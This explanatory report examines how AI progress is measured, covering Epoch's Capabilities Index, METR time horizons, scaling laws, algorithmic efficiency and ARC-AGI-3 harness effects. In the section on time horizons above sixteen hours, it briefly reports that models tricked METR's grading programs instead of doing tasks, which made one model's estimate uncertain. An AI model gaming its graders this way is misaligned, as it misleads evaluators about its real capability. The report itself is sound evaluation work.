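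Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, first with a clustering program and then by comparing the models' names and sizes, which left 591. Two larger samples with less strict filtering gave very similar results, so exact copies probably didn't create their general factor. But models with different names can still be variants of the same original model, so the sample may contain far fewer than 591 independent cases.

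Even separately developed models learn from much of the same text. Krakauer points out that this could make their scores correlate without any shared mechanism for solving problems. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered a similar explanation for the general factor in human test scores in 1916, proposing that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. If each test used a random 500 out of 1,000 unrelated and equally important abilities, any two tests would share about 250 of their 500. Their scores would then have a correlation of about 0.5, close to the average between human tests, even though no general ability exists.

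The strength of the common factor also depends on which benchmarks are included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% factor as evidence of a general capability, but also says it suggests that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. Adding a test similar to those already included strengthens the common factor without measuring any new ability.

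The rules for including models also favour a common factor. The ECI requires a model to have results on at least four benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues avoided systems that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark. These rules are sensible for estimating overall capability, but they exclude narrow specialists such as the chess engine Stockfish, which can't attempt enough of the tests. A common factor found among systems built to do many things can't show how closely those abilities are connected in AI systems generally.

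Epoch describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

The difference matters for forecasts of breadth. In a deep world, progress on the tasks that developers measure should carry over to tasks they have ignored. In a contingent world, each new domain needs its own data and effort, so breadth would grow only while developers kept supplying both. Epoch considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger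 evidence, but training on that data could still improve performance in other domains.

Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual task that they couldn't have been trained on, then checking whether the results follow the general component. A strong match would support the deep view. Choosing the task is difficult because outsiders don't know what developers included in the training data.

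## Plotting capability over time

Two charts appear in most arguments about how fast AI is improving. One plots the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score fitted from many benchmarks. The highest ECI score to date has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024. The other plots the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with 50% success. That chart curves steeply upwards. Both charts cover many of the same models, so the two trends must conflict less than they appear to.

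### The ECI record since GPT-4

Epoch AI draws its trend through the models that set a new record when they came out. These are some of them, in data from 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
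| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-4 led for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The record score rose by less than 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and then by about 14 points in the seven months to o1.

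In an earlier analysis of models released from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed. It fitted two straight lines joined at a single date, and tried 5,000 possible dates. The best fit joined the lines at 8 April 2024. The record rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after.

The estimates are very uncertain because the analysis used only 17 record scores. Epoch resampled the data many times and refitted the lines, which gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope and 13 to 18 for the later one. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its date could fall between March 2023 and August 2024. The evidence that there was a bend is stronger. Two joined lines scored better than a single line in 90% of the resampled datasets on AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra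 parameters, and in about 80% on BIC, which has a heavier penalty.

In the September 2026 analysis, Epoch instead fitted one line to reasoning models and another to non-reasoning models. The record rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, and by 6 points a year for the others. On o1-mini's release date, the reasoning line is about 5 points above the other, so there was a jump as well as faster growth. If the reasoning line continues, a record-setting model at the start of 2027 would score about 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176.

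The slope of the slower line depends heavily on GPT-4's score. A straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, rises 5.8 points a year. It would rise 8.6 points a year if GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its interval, and 3.9 if it were at the top. The size of the speed-up is therefore quite uncertain, but all of these slopes are well below 14 points a year.

### Rating tasks by how long people take

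METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, needed a difficulty scale that would suit both very weak and very strong models, so it chose the time a skilled person takes to do the task. Most of its tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it pays to attempt the tasks have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems.

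The current set has 228 tasks. About four people typically attempt each one, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes after 1 hour and 4 hours average to 2 hours. For the 29% of tasks without enough usable attempts, METR used an expert's estimate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the easy end of the scale, 66 one-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds.

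METR runs each model six times on each task, then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The slope β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and α sets the height of the curve. The 50% time horizon h is the task length at which p is 0.5. The left side is then zero, so

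h = 2^(α/β)

Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. Setting the left side to ln 4, or about 1.39, gives an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. The model's horizon is therefore about two hours or about half an hour, depending on how reliable we need the model to be.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR warns that its testers come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

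Marcus argues in *The latest AI scaling graph* that rating difficulty by human time is a flawed premise. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR's human testers were few and unrepresentative. Slow testers would distort the level of the horizons more than the trend. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. The trend would be wrong only if the error depended on task length. This could happen, because METR averages only the successful attempts, and the people who finish the hardest tasks may be the most skilled.

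### From two seconds to sixteen hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for most of the models below. METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in May 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
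| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

People quote very different doubling times for this series because they use different starting dates and versions of the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has more tasks than the original version. The last column shows each doubling time as yearly growth.

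| Models | Version | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| since 2023 | 1.0 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

Changing the tasks and the testing software shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR notes that the new doubling time is within the old one's confidence interval, but someone comparing the two charts could still mistake the effects of the revised test for a change in AI capability.

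In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and that of Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The doubling times in the table date from before the correction, so the shorter ones are probably slightly too short. The effect on the trend is small, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest rate in the table.

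### Why the scale fails above sixteen hours

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people 8 hours or less. The longest tasks in the current set take about 30 hours. When a model solves many of the longest tasks, the data still set a lower limit on its horizon but hardly constrain the upper limit.

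METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress if horizons double every 131 days. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to estimate. METR searches each model's runs for cases where the model tricked the grading program instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating, and METR did not consider either figure robust. The larger figure is about 24 times the smaller, or 4.6 doublings. The gap is so large because a model near the end of the scale fails few long tasks. If some of those failures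 are counted as successes, there is little data left to show where the model's success rate falls, and the estimated 50% point moves far beyond the longest task in the set.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and four attempts at least $32,000. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to take part.

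METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It includes much longer tasks, with estimates of how long they take humans, and more open-ended ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

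### Why only one of the charts curves

The horizon chart curves because its vertical axis is in minutes. We can rewrite METR's formula using the horizon h:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

This has the same form as the ECI formula, in which a model's score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Here the logarithm of the horizon replaces capability, and the logarithm of human time replaces difficulty. If log₂ h rises by the same amount each year, h grows exponentially. METR often plots the horizon on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling has the same height, and the series then looks roughly straight too.

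The two series also agree quite well on the size of the gains. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled about 5.5 times and the ECI rose by 24 points, or 4.3 points per doubling. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 1.3 times and the ECI rose by 5 points, or 3.9 points per doubling. At about 4 points per doubling, Epoch's slope of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 104 days, which is between METR's estimates of 89 and 131 days.

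### The dispute over units

The unit we choose affects what we can say about the speed of progress. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts, so we can compare the size of two gains. Celsius is an interval scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero degrees isn't the absence of heat. A ratio scale, such as length or time, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

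Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't necessarily mean doubling its capability, even though minutes are a ratio scale. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain between them would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is 1.3 doublings out of about 14 since GPT-2. On the ECI, it is 5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but any exponential series eventually produces comparisons like the one in minutes.

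The logarithmic reading seems to measure ability better. The time people need for a task tends to multiply as the task gets harder for them. An adult who knows the multiplication tables answers in a second, while a child working it out may need a minute, but few people would call the adult 60 times better at mathematics. If the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, steady gains in ability will produce exponential growth in time horizons.

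The horizon is also a poor guide to economic value. Minutes suit this purpose better, because employers pay for work by the hour, but doing the graded tasks in METR's set isn't the same as doing a job. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. The length of task that its AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

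Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of human time aren't necessarily equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises close to linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method did. Models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so a small gain in ability could have produced a large gain in the horizon.

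The ECI has a different problem, which is that the gaps between its scores depend on the link function, the assumed curve that converts a benchmark score into the difference between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. With Epoch's S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is about the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. With a straight line, which Ho and colleagues found to fit about equally well, the first gain is more than three times the second.

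The choice of measure may not change the overall shape of the chart much. Each model's ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with its rank among all models, and plotting either one gives a similar chart. But this isn't very reassuring, because rank is clearly a bad measure of progress. If a company released one large upgrade as a hundred small ones, the best model's rank would climb a hundred places instead of one.

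Benchmark makers also choose tasks with current models in mind, since a test that every model passes or every model fails can't show which are better. The tests therefore change as models improve. The ECI formula allows for this by giving each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, but it assumes the curves all have the same basic shape. If they don't, a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of progress.

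### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Growth in both series sped up in 2024. Epoch found that METR's time horizons began growing about 40% faster in October of that year, six months after its estimated date for the speedup in the ECI. The two speedups may not be independent evidence of faster progress, because both could come from the same change in the tests.

Many new benchmarks around 2024 concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the ECI data, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so a given gain in capability raises the score faster. METR's tasks also change in kind as they get harder. Roughly the easiest quarter are very short, and the rest are mostly longer projects. The record started rising faster at about the point where models had finished the short tasks and moved on to the long ones.

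Long tasks should separate models more sharply than short ones. If one model gets each step right 90% of the time and another 95%, they differ by 5 percentage points on a one-step task. On a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row, their success rates are 12% and 36%. A single curve fitted to both kinds of task will have a slope somewhere between the gentle one that fits short tasks and the steep one that fits long tasks. The measured horizon could then rise slowly through the short tasks and quickly through the long ones, even if ability rose at a constant rate.

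An odd property of METR's estimates supports this explanation. If we change the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on every short task it failed, its time horizon falls by about 25%. Better results on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper, and the steeper curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for the bend in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from individual mathematics questions, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to part of each series and tested how well they predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly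 as well. The broad conclusions were the same when Epoch repeated the test with values filled in between releases, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests that developers' recent training hasn't focused on WeirdML's conditions, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML also has a gentle slope in the ECI fit, so if steeper tests caused the bends in the other measures, we would expect WeirdML to show none. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to settle whether steeper tests were the cause. The mathematics index can't settle this either, because most of the benchmarks it combines are newer and harder.

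METR defends its exponential trend by noting that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. This supports exponential growth in general but doesn't show whether the rate changed in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their method doesn't use release dates.

The evidence for the jump is stronger than the evidence for the steeper slope. In December 2024 o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, and the best model without reasoning training, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. Their 90% intervals don't overlap. A change in the tests over time can't explain a gap between two models from the same month, although a set of tests that favours reasoning could have widened it. So reasoning models probably brought a real gain on this kind of test. How much faster progress has been since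 then is less certain, because the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Checking a claim of acceleration

A newer claim came in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

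The estimate depends on which models are included. METR counted models that Anthropic hasn't released, and including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The claim is also about only one company. In Epoch's public data, Anthropic's best score rose 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5. Some of that acceleration was catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, while Fable 5 set the overall record.

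The result depends on the date chosen for the change. If we split the overall ECI record at GPT-5 in August 2025, it rose by about 15 points a year both before and after. If we split it at GPT-5 Pro, released two months later with almost the same score, it rose by 13 points a year before and 18 after. A fit that uses every record score and considers many possible dates, like Epoch's analysis of 2024, is less sensitive to this choice.

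When a trend bends, the analyst should check whether the tasks, the software and the budget stayed the same. If the set of tasks has grown, the analyst should recalculate the old models' scores and report both trends, as METR did with its doubling times of 165 and 131 days. Fitting the short and long tasks separately also helps to show whether the bend appears within each group or only where they join.

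The change can be checked against individual benchmarks. One that covers the whole period is best, especially if developers haven't trained for it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't fully run this check.

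An analyst can check whether the bend depends on the choice of link function or scale by refitting the index with a straight line or an asymmetric curve instead of the usual S-shape, and by plotting horizons both in minutes and in doublings. A bend that appears under only one of these choices may come from the formula.

The claim that progress sped up is about the ratio of two slopes, so it needs an interval for that ratio, which intervals for individual models don't provide. Epoch's ratio for 2024 has a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1, which excludes 1 but allows anything from a modest speed-up to a tripling. Such an interval also assumes the earlier period is a fair baseline. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the 1.9 would be a return to normal.

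## Plotting capability against compute

To predict what would happen if AI developers stopped buying more chips, we need to plot capability against compute rather than time. This is hard because developers have increased both training compute and inference compute while also improving their algorithms, and each of these raises scores.

### Training compute and prediction error

Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Loss measures how badly it does this, and it is high when the model gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as training compute C grows:

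loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed law in 2022. Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same compute but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on nearly five times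 as much text, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. It also did better than Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks.

Neither law predicts how much better a model gets at chemistry or planning when its loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a model can reduce it by learning things that don't help with a given task.

Even if a model's ability rises steadily with compute, its score on a benchmark may not. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), describe models that share a training recipe with

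capability = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute in FLOP and b is higher for better algorithms. Their average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. The table shows what happens when we put five models, each with ten times the compute of the last, through their S-shaped score formula. Both benchmarks are invented and have the same difficulty. The narrow one has a slope of 6 and the wide one a slope of 2.

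| Training compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the narrow benchmark | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Score on the wide benchmark | 18% | 32% | 50% | 68% | 82% |

Capability rises by the same amount at every step in the table, so the third model's jump to 50% on the narrow benchmark comes from the benchmark. Someone who had tested only the two smallest models on it would probably not expect that score. Researchers call abilities that appear this abruptly "emergent".

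An S-shaped curve also fits real scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Owen (2024) compared several curves linking model scale to benchmark scores and found the S-shaped one most accurate. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted improvements well over limited ranges, but that simple ones sometimes break down.

### Observational scaling laws

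The cleanest way to relate compute to task performance is to train a series of models that differ only in compute. Few organisations can afford this, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that other people had already trained. Their method works like this:

1. Collect scores for many models on a few standard benchmarks, and estimate the missing ones.
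2. Reduce the scores to a few principal components, and treat these as the model's capabilities.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on some other task from a weighted sum of the components, P.
4. Within one reference family of models, fit a straight line between P and the logarithm of training compute.
5. Use that line to convert any model's P into the compute that the reference family would have needed to match it.

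Suppose the reference family's P is 0 at 10^23 FLOP and rises by 2 for every tenfold increase in compute. To match another company's model with a P of 1, the reference family would need 10^23.5 FLOP, or about 3.2 × 10^23. If the other company used only 10^23 FLOP, its training was about 3.2 times as efficient for this task.

Ruan and colleagues used 77 models, seven benchmarks and three components to predict scores on harder tasks outside those benchmarks, including some that other researchers had called emergent. Their predictions were more accurate than those from laws based on compute or parameter counts alone. The comparison slightly favors their method, though, because it starts from benchmark scores, which already reflect how good each model turned out to be. To forecast a model that nobody has trained yet, we still need the line from compute to capability, and that line holds only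 for the model family it was fitted to.

The capability index of Ho and colleagues provides a later test of this line, because they calculated it without using compute data. Capability still rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They had enough data to measure the slope k in three of Meta's model families, with four models in each. It was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1.

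Based on the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales, one unit of this capability is about 23 ECI points. Ten times the training compute would therefore add about 9 ECI points with the average slope, 11 with the steepest and 6 with the shallowest. The low slope for LLaMA 3.1 is consistent with the flattening that Zhou and colleagues found in the ability scores of the largest Llama models. But all 12 models come from one company, and none had the long-reasoning training that newer models get.

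### Chips, spending and algorithms

DeepMind estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, combining factors of 1.5 for cheaper computation, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, which is close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs.

Because the factors multiply, we compare their contributions using logarithms. Cheaper computation accounts for 17% of the growth, spending for 38% and algorithms for 45%. So more than a third of the growth depends on companies continuing to raise their budgets. Algorithms, the largest factor, are also the hardest to measure.

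For example, Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. They use the slope k to calculate how much of each model's capability comes from compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The part attributed to algorithms grew by 0.297 units a year among leading models, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. A lower k means that less of the capability comes from compute and more from algorithms. The estimated factor is 4 with the slope from LLaMA 2 and 20 with the slope from LLaMA 3.1. Including statistical error, it ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50. They find the LLaMA 3.1 result suspicious but had no strong reason to leave it out.

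The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient in a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. Its experiments with small models found a gain of only about 8 times over LSTMs, an older type of network. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones, and allowing for this raised the estimated gain to about 3,360 times, including a factor of 3.7 from balancing model size and the amount of training text as Chinchilla's designers did. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny training run today, a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency only 20 times, less than the 32 times from better hardware. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate at every scale because they had too little data to test whether it varies.

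The compute needed to run a model and the compute needed to train it can fall at different rates. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the prices of freely downloadable models to estimate that algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a fixed benchmark score by a factor of about 3 a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools this with three estimates for training and gets a factor of 2.5 a year. He notes that the existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

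| Estimate | Compute it refers to | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, used by DeepMind | training | 3 | |
| Language models over a decade | training | 2.7 | |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small models | training | 1.3 | |
| Ho and colleagues | training | 6 | 1–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | inference | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |
| Tadepalli | mostly inference | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

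Estimates of the share of recent progress that came from algorithms are closer together. DeepMind's arithmetic gives 45%. In Ho and colleagues' results, capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total and by 0.297 units at fixed compute, which gives a share of 54%. Tadepalli cites an estimate that algorithms produced 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons, and allows for a range of 31% to 71%. These figures aren't fully independent and they use different measures of progress, but roughly half is a reasonable working assumption.

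### What ten times the compute buys

The record ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. To convert this into points per tenfold increase in compute, we divide it by the number of tenfold increases in a year:

points per tenfold = points per year ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth of compute)

| Measure of compute | Growth per year | Tenfold increases per year | ECI points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
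| Effective, DeepMind's figure | 10 times | 1.00 | 15 |
| Effective, if algorithms improve 6 times a year | 22.5 times | 1.35 | 11 |
| Physical, growing fivefold | 5 times | 0.70 | 21 |
| Physical, growing fourfold | 4 times | 0.60 | 25 |

The figures of 21 and 25 points for each tenfold increase in physical compute overstate what a company would gain from ten times the chips alone, because the models behind the trend also had better algorithms each year. In Meta's model families, where the training recipe stayed the same, ten times the compute added only about 9 points.

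The mistake has the opposite effect if physical compute stops growing, because a forecaster using the line for physical compute would then expect no progress. Algorithms that improve threefold a year would still add 0.48 orders of magnitude of effective compute each year, or about 7 points. Ho and colleagues' estimate for fixed training compute is also equivalent to about 7 points a year, with a range of 2 to 11. Progress might still slow, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

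Effective compute is the better choice for the horizontal axis, but the points will lie on a line by construction if we estimate algorithmic progress as whatever capability compute doesn't explain and then combine it with compute. To avoid this, an analyst should estimate algorithmic progress from different tests than those plotted on the vertical axis.

A more basic weakness of any fit that includes the leading models of 2026 is that their developers don't disclose how much compute they used. Suppose two models are 30 ECI points apart and outsiders estimate that the newer one used 100 times as much compute, which gives a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase. If it really used a third of the estimate, the slope is about 20, and if it used three times the estimate, the slope is about 12. Meta's model families are useful because outsiders know their training compute, but those models are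 now old.

It is also becoming less clear which compute to count. A small model trained on a larger model's output benefits from the compute that went into the larger one, so Ho and colleagues leave such models out of this part of their analysis. Since the ECI uses each model's best result, some of the 15 points a year came from models that generate longer reasoning before they answer.

### Progress at a fixed cost

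We can separate the effect of better models from the effect of higher spending on inference by plotting scores against the cost of getting them. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this cost by multiplying the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest token prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. They then measured how fast scores rose, with and without holding cost fixed.

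They measured progress in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the log-odds rose by 1.30 a year among models that offered a new best combination of score and price. At a fixed cost, they rose by 0.68 a year. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. About half of the progress was therefore associated with spending more per question.

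The seven models that set score records improved by 1.00 a year, 48% faster than the trend at fixed cost. On a mathematics benchmark and the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the record-setters improved only 14% and 12% faster. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, raised scores on these two without directly making the models more expensive to run.

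### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and their score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's flagship model under two harnesses, both published on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories to save space.

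| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

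The reasoning setting is a poor measure of inference compute here. On the Provider Adapter, total cost falls as reasoning effort rises, probably because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. A chart with "reasoning effort" on the horizontal axis would therefore run from the most expensive setting to the least expensive.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as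 many output tokens.

OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers get. It has an obvious interest in higher scores, but I think its argument holds for measuring what the product can do, because customers don't have to use a system that loses its own plans. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to handle the plain interface, and that using the same interface for everyone makes comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize now reports both results.

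Either harness can be used to plot a trend, as long as every model is tested on the same one. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. This exaggerated the gain, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The gain on that harness is still very large.

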